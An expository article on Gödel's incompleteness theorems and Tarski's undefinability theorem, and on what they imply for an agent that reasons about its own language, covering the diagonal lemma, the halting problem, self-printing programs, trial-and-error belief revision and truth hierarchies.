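# Gödel's and Tarski's theorems and the limits of an agent's reasoning about its own language

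## What do Gödel's and Tarski's theorems say?

Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Tarski's undefinability theorem are results of mathematical logic from the early 1930s about formal languages rich enough to describe their own sentences. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel studied sets of axioms for whole-number arithmetic that are free of contradiction and that a program could list. He proved that for any such set, some sentence of its language can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, and that the set cannot prove that it is free of contradiction. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved that a formal language this rich contains no formula that holds of exactly its true sentences.

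The theorems are primarily about mathematics, but they are also relevant to any agent that stores its beliefs as sentences and derives new ones by rule. An agent's representation language is the language in which it states its beliefs and hypotheses. If that language includes arithmetic, it can also express claims about the agent's own sentences and proofs. The theorems then limit the agent's ability to prove or refute claims in the language, to define truth for the language within it, and to prove its own consistency. How far these limits reach depends on the theorems' exact conditions, which popular accounts tend to omit.

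Gödel found his incompleteness theorems while trying to help David Hilbert's programme, which they ended up damaging. Hilbert wanted to put all of mathematics into axioms and then prove, by elementary means, that no contradiction follows from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, Gödel set out in 1930 to prove from arithmetic that the theory of real numbers is consistent. He needed a notion of truth for this, ran into the liar paradox, and concluded that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. This gave him a version of Tarski's theorem before he had the incompleteness theorems. He announced the first incompleteness theorem in a discussion remark at a conference in Königsberg that September. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, worked out the second for himself within weeks, but Zach, in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare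 Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*, notes that Gödel already had it by then.

### Languages, theories and the standard model

A formal language has a fixed set of symbols and mechanical rules for which strings of them count as sentences. The symbols of the language of arithmetic are 0, S ("the number after"), +, ×, =, brackets, variables, and the logical signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then), ↔ (if and only if), ∀ (for every) and ∃ (there is). The number 3 has the name SSS0, and logicians call such a name a numeral. The string ∀x ¬(Sx = 0) is a sentence meaning that zero comes after no number. The string ∃y (x = y + y) leaves the variable x open, so it is neither true nor false by itself. It expresses the property of being even.

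The standard model of this language consists of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with ordinary addition and multiplication. A sentence is true if it holds in this model, whether or not it can be proved.

A theory is a set of axioms together with everything one can prove from them. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA). It includes seven simple axioms for S, + and ×, which by themselves form a weak theory called Robinson arithmetic (Q). PA adds induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each formula of the language, so it has infinitely many, but a program can recognise them by their shape.

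A theory refutes a sentence if it proves the sentence's negation. It is consistent if it never both proves and refutes the same sentence, sound if it proves only truths, and complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* (2024) points out, so it is trivially complete.

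### Turning sentences into numbers

Arithmetic is about numbers, so Gödel began by giving every string of symbols its own number. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* (1931) assigns 1 to the symbol 0, 3 to the successor sign (written f), 5 to "not", 7 to "or", 9 to "for all", 11 and 13 to the brackets, and larger numbers to the variables. A string's number is the product of the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 … in order, each raised to the number of the symbol in that position.

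The numeral for 1 is f0. Its symbols have the numbers 3 and 1, so its code is 2³ × 3¹ = 24. The numeral for 2 is ff0, with code 2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 1,080. We can recover ff0 from 1,080 because 1,080 has only one prime factorization, and its exponents, 3, 3 and 1, are the numbers of the symbols f, f and 0. A proof is a list of formulas, so we can give it a single number by applying the same method to the codes of its lines. These numbers get very large quickly, but their size doesn't affect the argument. Any other scheme would work if a program could translate in both directions. Below, ⌜A⌝ stands for the numeral for the code of A.

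Claims about strings have now become claims about numbers. Gödel wrote out a chain of 45 definitions, from "x is divisible by y" up to "x is a proof of the formula y", each of which a finite computation can check. But under his forty-sixth definition, a formula is provable if it has a proof of any length, so a search for a proof stops if one exists and otherwise runs for ever. The provable formulas are therefore computably enumerable, which means that a program allowed to run for ever can list them. For arithmetic they are not decidable, which means that no program always halts with the right answer about whether a given formula is provable.

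If a program can decide some property of numbers, the language of arithmetic has a formula for that property, and even the weak theory Q proves every correct instance of the formula and refutes every incorrect one. Let T be any theory that contains Q and has axioms that a program can recognise. Let Prf(x, y) be the formula for "x codes a proof in T of the sentence coded by y", and let Prov(y) be short for ∃x Prf(x, y). Whenever T proves A, it also proves Prov(⌜A⌝), because some particular number n codes the proof of A, and T proves Prf(n, ⌜A⌝). When T does not prove A, there is no similar guarantee that it proves ¬Prov(⌜A⌝), because that would require ruling out infinitely many possible proofs at once.

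### The diagonal lemma

The lemma concerns any formula B(x) with one open variable. For each such formula there is a sentence D for which T proves

D ↔ B(⌜D⌝).

In words, D is provably equivalent to the claim that D has the property B. The construction takes five steps.

1. Define an operation on codes. If n is the code of a formula F(x), let d(n) be the code of F(n), the sentence that results from putting the numeral for n in place of x. In short, d feeds a formula its own code number.
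2. A program can carry out this operation, so there is a formula Diag(x, y) for "y = d(x)". For each particular n, T proves that d(n) is the one and only y that satisfies Diag(n, y).
3. Given B, let F(x) be the formula ∃y (Diag(x, y) ∧ B(y)). It means: the result of feeding formula number x its own code has property B.
4. Let m be the code of F(x), and let D be the sentence F(m). By the definition in step 1, the code of D is d(m).
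5. Written out, D is ∃y (Diag(m, y) ∧ B(y)). T proves that the only such y is d(m), which is the code of D. So T proves that D holds if and only if B(⌜D⌝) does.

The philosopher W. V. Quine used an English version of the trick, along these lines: "has under a thousand letters when it follows its own quotation" has under a thousand letters when it follows its own quotation. Without using a word like "this", the sentence describes how to build a string that turns out to be the sentence itself. Gödel made the same point in a footnote answering the suspicion that his sentence was circular. His sentence first refers to a definite formula, and the formula turns out to be the sentence itself "only subsequently (and in some way by accident)".

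The lemma establishes a provable equivalence of truth values, not of meaning, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against relying on the description of D as a sentence about itself. The proofs below use only the equivalence. Gödel needed the lemma only for provability, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated the general version in 1934.

### Tarski's theorem

Tarski's Convention T requires a definition of truth to yield every equivalence of the form "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. In everyday English, this requirement leads to a contradiction. Tarski's popular article *Truth and Proof* (1969) gives an example, a sentence printed in red which states that the sentence printed in red on that page is false. By Convention T, that sentence is true if and only if it is false.

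The diagonal lemma lets us construct this liar sentence in arithmetic. Suppose the language of T had a formula True(x) for which T proved True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. Applying the lemma to ¬True(x) gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). But T also proves L ↔ True(⌜L⌝) by assumption, so T is inconsistent. A consistent theory that contains Q therefore has no such formula. Tarski's own version, in his 1933 monograph, is a little stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006), for any formula proposed as a definition of truth, the theory can derive the negation of one of the required equivalences. The equivalence for L is an example.

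The theorem can also be stated without reference to any theory. The axioms of Q are true in the standard model, so the equivalences that Q proves are true there too. If some formula of arithmetic held of exactly the codes of the true sentences, L would be both true and not true. So no truth predicate for arithmetic exists within arithmetic, whatever axioms one adopts. Tarski concluded that a definition of truth for a language belongs in a richer language, which he called the metalanguage.

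"Provable in T" is definable in arithmetic and "true" is not, so the provable sentences and the true sentences cannot be the same. If T is sound, then some true sentence has no proof in T, which makes T incomplete. Gödel began with this argument, but it does not identify a particular unprovable sentence, and it relies on a notion of truth that several philosophers in his Vienna circle thought disreputable. So he proved the result again using only provability.

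### The first incompleteness theorem

Apply the diagonal lemma to ¬Prov(x). This gives a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

Suppose T proves G. That proof can be checked within T, so T proves Prov(⌜G⌝), and by the equivalence it also proves ¬G. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

Suppose instead that T proves ¬G. Then T proves Prov(⌜G⌝), the claim that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, no such number exists, and T proves this case by case, showing that 0 does not code a proof of G, that 1 does not, and so on for every number. This is not a contradiction, because no single proof combines all these cases. Gödel ruled it out by assuming that T is ω-consistent, which means that T never proves that a number with some property exists while also proving, for each number, that it lacks the property. A weaker assumption, 1-consistency, is enough. It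 requires that T prove no false claim that a search succeeds.

The extra assumption matters because a consistent theory can still prove something false. Gödel pointed out that adding ¬G to a consistent theory leaves it consistent, but the new theory proves that G has a proof in the original theory, although no such proof exists.

In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the assumption by changing the sentence. Rosser's sentence R is provably equivalent to the statement that, for every proof of R, some number smaller than its code is the code of a proof of ¬R. Suppose T is consistent and proves R, by a proof with code n. Then no number below n codes a proof of ¬R, and T can check this because there are only finitely many such numbers. So T proves that R has a proof with no smaller proof of ¬R, which is equivalent to ¬R, and this contradicts T's consistency. Now suppose instead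 that T proves ¬R, by a proof with code n. T can check that no number up to n codes a proof of R, and any proof of R with a larger code would have the smaller number n coding a proof of ¬R. So T proves R, which is again a contradiction. Both arguments require T to check only finitely many numbers, so consistency alone is enough to show that T proves neither R nor ¬R.

If T is consistent, then G has no proof in T. G is equivalent to the statement that it has no such proof, so G is true if T is consistent. The second theorem is about T's consistency.

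### The second incompleteness theorem

Let Con(T) be the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), which expresses that T is consistent. The argument above, that a consistent T does not prove G, is elementary. If T can carry it out, then T proves Con(T) → G, so a proof of Con(T) in T would give a proof of G. Since a consistent T does not prove G, it does not prove Con(T) either.

What remains is to show that T can carry out the argument. Gödel only sketched this part, and Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays wrote the first detailed proof in 1939. The modern treatment isolates three properties of the provability formula, the derivability conditions. With □A as shorthand for Prov(⌜A⌝), the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* states them in this order:

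- P1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- P2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- P3: T proves □A → □□A.

P1 holds because T can check any given proof. P2 holds because a proof of A → B, a proof of A and one more line make a proof of B. P3 is P1 formalized as a theorem of T, and proving it for PA takes about a dozen pages of tedious detail. The derivation from these conditions is short. T proves G → ¬□G, which is equivalent to G → (□G → 0 = 1). By P1 and P2, T proves □G → □(□G → 0 = 1), and by P2 again □G → (□□G → □(0 = 1)). P3 supplies □□G from □G, so T proves □G → □(0 = 1). The contrapositive is Con(T) → ¬□G, and T proves that ¬□G is equivalent to G, so T proves Con(T) → G.

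Whether T can prove its consistency statement depends on how that statement expresses provability. Under Rosser's artificial notion, a proof of a sentence counts only when no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. T can easily prove the consistency statement built from this notion. When T is consistent, Rosser's notion picks out the same sentences as the ordinary one, but it does not meet all three conditions. The three conditions also yield Löb's theorem, a sharper result about which sentences of the form "if S is provable, then S" a theory can prove.

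A theory's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The lack of such a proof still damaged Hilbert's programme, which was supposed to prove the consistency of all of mathematics using elementary arithmetic. Elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the consistency of a stronger theory that contains it.

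### A shorter route through the halting problem

Computer programs give a quicker proof of incompleteness. The halting problem asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing's work of 1936 led to the result that no program answers this correctly in every case. If some program H did, we could write a program K that takes the text of a program p as input and uses H to find out whether p halts when run on its own text. K then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". When run on its own text, K would halt if and only if it did not halt, so H cannot exist. This argument uses the same step as the diagonal lemma, with programs in place of formulas.

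"Program p halts on input i" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, because it is equivalent to the claim that some number codes a finished computation of p on i. Let T be a theory that contains Q, has axioms a program can list, and proves no false claim that a program halts. If T were complete, a program could decide the halting problem by listing T's theorems until either "p halts on i" or its negation appeared. No program can decide the halting problem, so T is incomplete. If p does halt on i, T can prove it by following the computation step by step. So when T can neither prove nor refute "p halts on i", p runs forever on i.

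We can write down such a program. Let E take a program p as input, search T's theorems for "p never halts on its own text", and stop if it finds that sentence. Suppose E runs on its own text. If it stopped, T would have proved a false sentence whose negation it can also prove. So if T is consistent, E runs for ever and T does not prove that it does. Similarly, if PA is consistent, a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA runs for ever, and by the second theorem PA cannot prove that it does. There are surprisingly small machines of this kind for standard set theory.

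Plain consistency is again enough if the argument uses the theory's own theorems instead of the halting problem. Suppose a program could decide what T proves. Then some formula B would represent provability in T: T would prove B(⌜A⌝) when it proves A, and ¬B(⌜A⌝) when it does not. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C that is provably equivalent to ¬B(⌜C⌝). If T proves C, it also proves B(⌜C⌝) and so refutes C, which makes T inconsistent. If T does not prove C, it proves ¬B(⌜C⌝) and therefore C, which is a contradiction. So no consistent theory that contains Q is decidable. A complete theory with listable axioms would be decidable, because a program could list its theorems until A or ¬A appeared. Therefore T is not complete.

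In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to every property that depends only on a program's input-output behaviour and that some programs have and others lack, such as "returns 0 on every input". Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have such a property. Suppose that program e has the property and a program that never halts lacks it. (In the opposite case, use the negation of the property.) To find out whether p halts on i, write a new program that runs p on i, discards the result, and then behaves like e. The new program has the property exactly if p halts on i, so a way of deciding the property would decide halting. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or what a program does in its first million steps. It also does not rule out settling the question for a great many individual programs.

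### The exact hypotheses

| Result | Axioms | Arithmetic | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarski: no formula holds of exactly the true sentences | none needed | a language with + and × on the natural numbers | not needed |
| Tarski: no formula has all the equivalences as theorems | any set | contains Q | consistent |
| First incompleteness theorem | computably enumerable | contains Q | consistent (for Gödel's own sentence, 1-consistent) |
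| Second incompleteness theorem | computably enumerable, with a provability formula that meets P1–P3 | somewhat more than Q; PA is ample | consistent |

A theory can "contain Q" without having Q's symbols. Set theory has no symbol for addition, but it qualifies because one can define numbers and their sums inside it and prove the translated axioms of Q. Many textbooks state the theorems for a decidable set of axioms, where the table has a computably enumerable one. Both versions cover the same theories, because if a program lists the axioms A₁, A₂, A₃, …, one can replace the n-th with n copies of itself joined by "and". The new axioms prove the same theorems, and a program can decide whether a given sentence is one of them.

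The first theorem needs each of its conditions. If the axioms need not be listable by a program, one can take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. The resulting theory is consistent and complete, but nobody can use it, because no program lists its axioms. If the theory need not be consistent, it can prove everything. A theory with too little arithmetic can also be complete. The theory of whole numbers with addition alone is complete and decidable, and Tarski showed the same for Euclidean geometry and for the real numbers with addition and multiplication. Although the real numbers include the whole numbers, no formula in the language of that theory singles out the whole numbers, so the coding used in Gödel's proof cannot be carried out there.

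### Two misreadings

For each theory of the right kind, Gödel's theorem gives a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor disprove. No single sentence is left open by every such theory, since one can always add the missing truth as an axiom. The enlarged theory then has a new Gödel sentence, and so on without end. Logicians call this essential incompleteness. The theorem therefore doesn't show that some truths are beyond all proof, as a popular gloss holds. Mathematicians can also sometimes prove a sentence that a theory leaves open without adding it as an axiom. Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers always end in zero, has had a proof since 1944, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it cannot be proved in PA.

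Wolchover's *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Quanta Magazine, May 2026) collects the views of six specialists. One of them, the logician Rachael Alvir, stressed that Gödel called his sentences undecidable only relative to one system, and that he hoped a succession of ever stronger systems might answer every well-posed question. The theorems do not refute that hope, but the reasons for accepting each stronger system have to come from outside the weaker one. There are arithmetical truths that even standard set theory cannot prove, and to establish them mathematicians would need principles that go beyond their ordinary methods.

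The theorems apply to formal theories, though a looser reading extends them to anything complicated enough, such as economies, brains or the universe. Complexity is not one of their hypotheses. Q has only seven simple axioms and is incomplete, while the theory of the real numbers, which covers all of Euclidean geometry, is complete. An economy has no axioms and proves nothing, so the theorems can't apply unless someone writes down a theory of it. Tarski's geometry is also a counterexample to Wolchover's opening claim that no formal system of mathematics can ever be complete.

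The physicist Claus Kiefer, another contributor to the essay, argues that a final theory of physics should contain no undecidable statements and that space and time should therefore consist of separate points. He is concerned about the continuum hypothesis, a claim about how many real numbers there are, which the standard axioms of set theory do not settle. Separate points might well remove that question from physics, but they would not remove incompleteness. A theory of infinitely many separate points in which one can add and multiply whole numbers of steps still contains ordinary arithmetic, so Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to it.

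## What would it mean for an agent to reason exhaustively about its own language, and when do the theorems apply?

Gödel's and Tarski's theorems are about theories, so applying them to an agent requires saying which theory the agent has. A simple model gives the agent a representation language, which includes the language of arithmetic, and a process that produces beliefs in that language. The process might be a program that starts from some axioms and adds a sentence to a list whenever a rule of inference yields one. The agent believes the sentences on the list. Suppose the process never removes a sentence and eventually lists every logical consequence of the listed sentences. Then the agent's beliefs form a theory with computably enumerable axioms. If they are consistent and include PA, all the theorems apply to them.

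### Believing every consequence

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent believes every consequence of its beliefs. It is false of people, who can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing every theorem. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* made the problem prominent. On Hintikka's account, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world compatible with its knowledge. All these worlds obey the laws of logic, so the agent counts as knowing everything that follows from what it knows.

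Hintikka first responded by treating the account as a description of what an agent can defend. Someone who accepts the axioms and denies a theorem has made a mistake that reasoning alone can expose. In 1975 he went further and allowed "impossible" worlds, which contain contradictions too well hidden for the agent to have found. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988), the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern instead distinguished implicit from explicit belief. An agent implicitly believes every sentence that is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and explicitly believes only the ones it is also aware of. These can be restricted in any way, for example to the sentences it can work out in a given time.

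Dropping omniscience does not help an agent settle more questions. Explicit beliefs are a subset of implicit ones, so if the implicit beliefs leave a sentence open, the explicit beliefs do too. An agent can settle more only if its beliefs are jointly inconsistent. For example, an agent could accept a sentence exactly when it begins with an even number of ¬ signs (zero counts as even). It would accept exactly one of A and ¬A for every sentence A, and a trivial program could predict all its verdicts. But it would accept both ∀x ¬(Sx = 0) and S0 = 0, which contradict each other.

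### The four demands

Exhaustive reasoning about a language here means meeting four demands. The table assumes that the agent believes the consequences of its beliefs.

| Demand | Theorem that blocks it | Conditions on the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Decide: for every sentence A, accept A or ¬A | first incompleteness theorem | consistent, contain Q, computably enumerable |
| Define truth: have a formula True(x) and accept True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every A | Tarski's theorem | consistent, contain Q |
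| Vouch for itself: prove that its own reasoning is consistent, or that whatever it proves is true | second incompleteness theorem | consistent, contain enough arithmetic, computably enumerable, with a provability formula that meets P1–P3 |
| Predict itself: work out, for every A, whether it will ever accept A | undecidability of provability | consistent, contain Q; the prediction method is a program |

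The third demand has a weaker version, that the agent prove its own consistency, and a stronger one, that it prove "if I prove A, then A" for every A. An agent that meets the stronger version proves "if I prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since it can refute 0 = 1, it concludes that it never proves 0 = 1, which is the statement of its consistency. The second incompleteness theorem therefore rules out both versions.

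An agent can meet one demand without meeting the others. An agent that believed exactly the true sentences of arithmetic would meet the first, but it would have no formula for truth, and no program could predict its beliefs.

Each demand also covers every sentence of the language, and a theory can fail it and still achieve a great deal. PA decides every sentence that a finite calculation can check. It can also define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity and prove the consistency of many weaker theories.

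### A program can contain its complete description

Popular accounts of these theorems sometimes conclude that a system rich enough to represent its own structure can only represent it in part. The worry is that a complete description would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. But programs that print their own text exist in every general-purpose programming language. Here is one in Python:

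```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half stores a template under the name s. The second half prints the template with a quoted copy of itself inserted at %r, and the doubled %% prints as a single %. The output is the program itself, character for character. The program avoids an infinite regress because it stores only part of its text and uses that part twice, once as the template and once as the quoted text inserted into it.

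The American logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938, now known as the recursion theorem. Let P be any program that takes two inputs. Then there is a program e that, on any input y, does what P does on the inputs e and y. In other words, a programmer can write a program as if it had access to its own complete text. The proof closely follows that of the diagonal lemma:

1. For any program x, let d(x) be the text of a program that, on input y, runs x on the inputs x and y. So d supplies a program with its own text.
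2. Let m be the program that, on inputs x and y, works out d(x) and then runs P on d(x) and y.
3. Let e be d(m). On input y, e runs m on m and y, and m then runs P on d(m) and y. Since d(m) is e, this is the result of running P on e and y.

If P prints its first input, e prints itself. If P is a theorem prover that treats its first input as a description of the reasoner, e is a theorem prover with a complete and correct description of its own program. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses this construction routinely. In one example, an agent and a small simulated universe refer to each other's source code this way, and the difficulties come from what the agent then proves.

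The obstacle is deriving all the consequences of the description. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) studies a learner that must work out when it can safely stop consulting its teacher, and shows that this can depend on a fact that no general method can extract from a program's text. In the simplest case, the program outputs 0 or 1 on every whole number, and the question is whether it ever outputs 1. A general method for answering this would solve the halting problem, as in the proof of Rice's theorem, because for any program p, one can write a program that outputs 1 on input n if p halts at exactly step n, and 0 otherwise.

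Particular programs can still be easy to analyse. Lu's example is a program that reads off the last three binary digits of a number, for which a short proof establishes everything the learner needs to know. Letting the agent rewrite itself doesn't remove the obstacle. Lu shows that if a program controls all the revisions, including revisions to the part that makes revisions, any resulting decision procedure can only answer questions that were already computable.

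### Accepting one's own standards

The second incompleteness theorem concerns agents whose beliefs a program can list. *Social Recognition and Economic Equilibrium* (Urai, 2006) proves a related result without this condition. It corrects the theorems of an earlier version, *Why there isn't a complete description of the human society, I* (2002). In Urai's model, an economic agent has a language, rules of inference and axioms at least as strong as a basic set theory B. A formula Acc(x) of B expresses that the agent finds the sentence with code x rationally acceptable. The standard of acceptance can be anything definable in set theory, even if no program can apply it.

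The proof assumes that the agent accepts every theorem of B, and that if it accepts A → C and A, it accepts C. Urai considers two properties that a rational standard should have. The standard is consistent if the agent never accepts both a sentence and its negation. It is introspectively complete if, whenever the agent accepts A, it also accepts that it accepts A. By the theorem, if the standard has both properties, the agent does not accept that the standard has both.

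The diagonal lemma gives a sentence U for which B proves U ↔ Acc(⌜¬U⌝). Suppose the standard has both properties. If the agent accepted ¬U, then by introspective completeness it would accept Acc(⌜¬U⌝), and therefore U, which would make it inconsistent. So it does not accept ¬U. B proves all of this, so an agent that accepted that its standard has both properties would also accept ¬Acc(⌜¬U⌝), which is equivalent to ¬U. It would then accept ¬U, which contradicts the conclusion that it does not.

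B therefore cannot prove that the standard has both properties, since the agent accepts whatever B proves. Tarski's theorem is a special case, because a truth predicate for B's own language would provably have both. Ordinary provability in set theory has both properties if set theory is consistent, although set theory cannot prove that it does. A rational economic agent can therefore have a standard that is consistent and introspectively complete, but it has to rely on that standard without a proof of these properties from B. The theorem doesn't support Urai's claim that no standard has both properties and that rationality cannot be defined.

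### Agents that fall outside the conditions

An agent can avoid some of the theorems by failing to meet their conditions, but each way of doing so has a drawback. One way is to use a weaker language, such as that of arithmetic with only addition, which Mojżesz Presburger, a student of Tarski's, studied in 1929. This arithmetic is decidable, so an agent with this language can settle every question it can state, though the time this takes grows extremely fast with the length of the question. The agent can state that every number is even or odd, but not that a number is prime. It also can't express "x codes a proof of y", so it can't ask whether its own reasoning is consistent.

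An agent can also escape the theorems by having inconsistent beliefs. But inconsistent beliefs imply every sentence, so they are useless as a guide to action. As Urai notes, an inconsistent view of the world makes every action rational. Some non-standard logics prevent a contradiction from implying everything, but they give up inferences that ordinary reasoning relies on. Fagin and Halpern modelled agents with several frames of mind, which can believe A in one frame and ¬A in another without combining them. Such an agent doesn't end up believing everything, but it misses any conclusion that needs premises from two frames.

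#### Beliefs revised by trial and error

The agents considered so far never withdraw a belief, and letting them do so changes more. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked which questions a program can answer if it may change its answer any finite number of times and need not indicate when it has finished. Logicians now call such questions limit computable. The halting problem is limit computable because a program can answer "p never halts", run p, and change its answer if p halts. The final answer is always right, but if p runs for ever, the first program can never rule out a change. Putnam proved that the limit-computable questions are exactly those that an ordinary program could decide if it could look up answers to the halting problem.

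The logician Robert Jeroslow applied this idea to whole systems of belief in 1975, calling them "experimental logics". Godziszewski defines an experimental logic in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* as a system that specifies, for each moment, which sentences the agent accepts and with what justification. A sentence is recurring if the agent accepts it at arbitrarily late times, and stable if, from some moment on, the agent always accepts it with the same justification. A logic is convergent if every recurring sentence is stable.

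The difference between recurring and stable sentences matters for a claim such as "some program on this infinite list never halts". An agent could justify the claim at each moment by pointing to the first program on the list that is still running. If every program eventually halts, the claim is false, but the agent accepts it forever, replacing each justification as it fails. Convergent experimental logics rule this out, and the sets of sentences they accept are exactly the limit-computable sets. *Trial and Error Mathematics I* (2016) studies quasidialectical systems, a later model of how mathematicians revise their theories, and proves that the sets these systems produce are also limit computable.

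A trial-and-error agent can meet the first demand. It goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each one if it is consistent with PA and the earlier verdicts, and otherwise accepting its negation. No program can decide whether a set of sentences is consistent, but the agent can assume that it is until it finds a contradiction, then revise the affected verdicts. The verdict on the tenth sentence may change up to 1,023 times, but it eventually settles. If PA is consistent, the final beliefs are consistent and complete. *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Salehi and Seraji, 2015) uses a construction of this kind to show that the version of the first incompleteness theorem that assumes only consistency does not extend beyond computably enumerable theories.

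However, the agent also has a false belief that it never corrects. Jeroslow proved that any consistent, limit-computable set of beliefs that contains PA and all its own consequences leaves out some true sentence of the kind "program p never halts". A complete agent that leaves out this sentence accepts its negation, so it settles on the false belief that p halts. Simply running p and waiting would have got the answer right in the end. So a trial-and-error agent whose settled beliefs include PA and all their own consequences can't be right in the end about every halting question.

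The list of sentences that PA leaves open is limit computable, so an agent can learn it by trial and error. The agent counts each sentence as open until it finds a proof or a refutation, and so changes its mind at most once about each one. Godziszewski takes a related result to show that trial and error cannot learn this list, but the result is about a different set. It shows that the theory one gets by adding to PA all the open sentences of the "never halts" kind, together with everything that follows from them, is not limit computable.

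The second incompleteness theorem also need not apply to an agent that reasons by trial and error. Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σn-definable theories*, modify the construction above by putting Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, first in the list of sentences. The agent accepts Con(PA) because it is consistent with PA. PA and Con(PA) together prove that the construction never produces a contradiction, so the agent can prove from its settled beliefs that those beliefs are consistent. The usual argument that this is impossible relies on the derivability conditions, which need not hold here because a sentence counts as a belief if the agent accepts it in the long run, even if there is no finite proof that it will.

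This agent correctly believes that it is consistent, but by Jeroslow's theorem it also believes that some program halts when it doesn't. Chao and Seraji prove that an agent without such false beliefs cannot prove that it lacks them, if its beliefs are limit computable and include PA and all their own consequences. An agent that reasons by trial and error can therefore prove its own consistency, but it cannot correctly prove that it is right whenever it believes that a program halts.

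#### Degrees of belief

An agent can also assign probabilities to sentences instead of accepting or rejecting them. It can give a Gödel sentence a probability of one half, so the theorems about sets of accepted sentences do not apply to it directly. But if its probabilities respect every logical relation between sentences and give the axioms of Q probability 1, no program can compute them.

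## Can an agent say what is true in its own language?

Tarski's theorem implies that if an agent's representation language includes arithmetic, and every sentence in it is either true or false, then the language cannot express which of its own sentences are true. This applies even to an agent that revises its beliefs by trial and error, although such an agent can end up with a verdict on every sentence of arithmetic.

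An agent needs a truth predicate to make claims about sentences that it cannot list, such as "everything that PA proves is true", or "something in Anna's notebook is false" when it has not read the notebook. It doesn't need one to assert a particular sentence, since it can assert 2 + 2 = 4 instead of "2 + 2 = 4 is true". It can also assert a finite list of sentences by joining them with "and".

### Truth for simple sentences

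Arithmetic can define truth for large classes of its own sentences. The simplest class contains the sentences with no quantifiers (∀ or ∃). An example is ¬(SS0 × SS0 = SSS0), which means that 2 × 2 is not 3. A program can determine whether such a sentence is true by computing both sides of each equation, marking the equation true or false, and applying the usual rules for ¬, ∧, ∨, → and ↔. In the example, the two sides are 4 and 3, so the equation is false and its negation is true.

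A program can decide whether a sentence without quantifiers is true, so arithmetic has a formula for this property, Tr₀(x). If such a sentence A is true, PA proves both A and Tr₀(⌜A⌝), and if A is false, PA refutes both. PA therefore proves Tr₀(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every such A.

The next class allows one layer of quantifiers. If B(x) has no quantifiers, then ∃x B(x) is true when B(n) is true for some number n. We can define Tr₁(⌜∃x B(x)⌝) as "for some n, Tr₀ holds of the code of B(n)", since a program can compute that code from n and the code of B. The clause for ∀ uses "for every n" instead, and the usual rules cover sentences that combine such parts. Repeating the step gives Tr₂ for sentences with quantifiers nested two deep, then Tr₃, and so on. For each of these formulas, PA proves all the required equivalences.

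Tarski's theorem rules out merging the levels into one formula. Defining a sentence as true if Tr₀ or Tr₁ or Tr₂ or any later formula holds of it would take infinitely many parts, and a formula is finite. We also cannot replace the parts with one formula that has the level as a variable, because each Tr is a new and longer formula built from the previous one.

At a single level, the liar sentence causes no contradiction. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L₀ that is provably equivalent to ¬Tr₀(⌜L₀⌝). L₀ contains quantifiers, so it is outside the class that Tr₀ covers. Tr₀ therefore does not hold of L₀, which makes L₀ true. A formula that covered every level would also cover its own liar sentence, and the contradiction would return.

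A class of sentences can define its own truth if it lacks negation. One example is the class of claims that a particular program halts. "It is true that p halts" is equivalent to the claim that a program that runs p until it stops will also halt, so it belongs to the same class. The denial, "p never halts", does not, so no liar sentence arises. Kripke (1975) points out in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* that one can still construct a sentence in this class that is equivalent to the claim that it is itself true.

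### Tarski's hierarchy of languages

Repeating Tarski's step from a language to its metalanguage gives a hierarchy. Let L₀ be a language without a truth predicate. L₁ adds a predicate True₁ that applies to the sentences of L₀, L₂ adds a predicate True₂ that applies to the sentences of L₁, and so on. None of these languages has a truth predicate for its own sentences. An agent that used all of them together would still have no truth predicate for the combined language.

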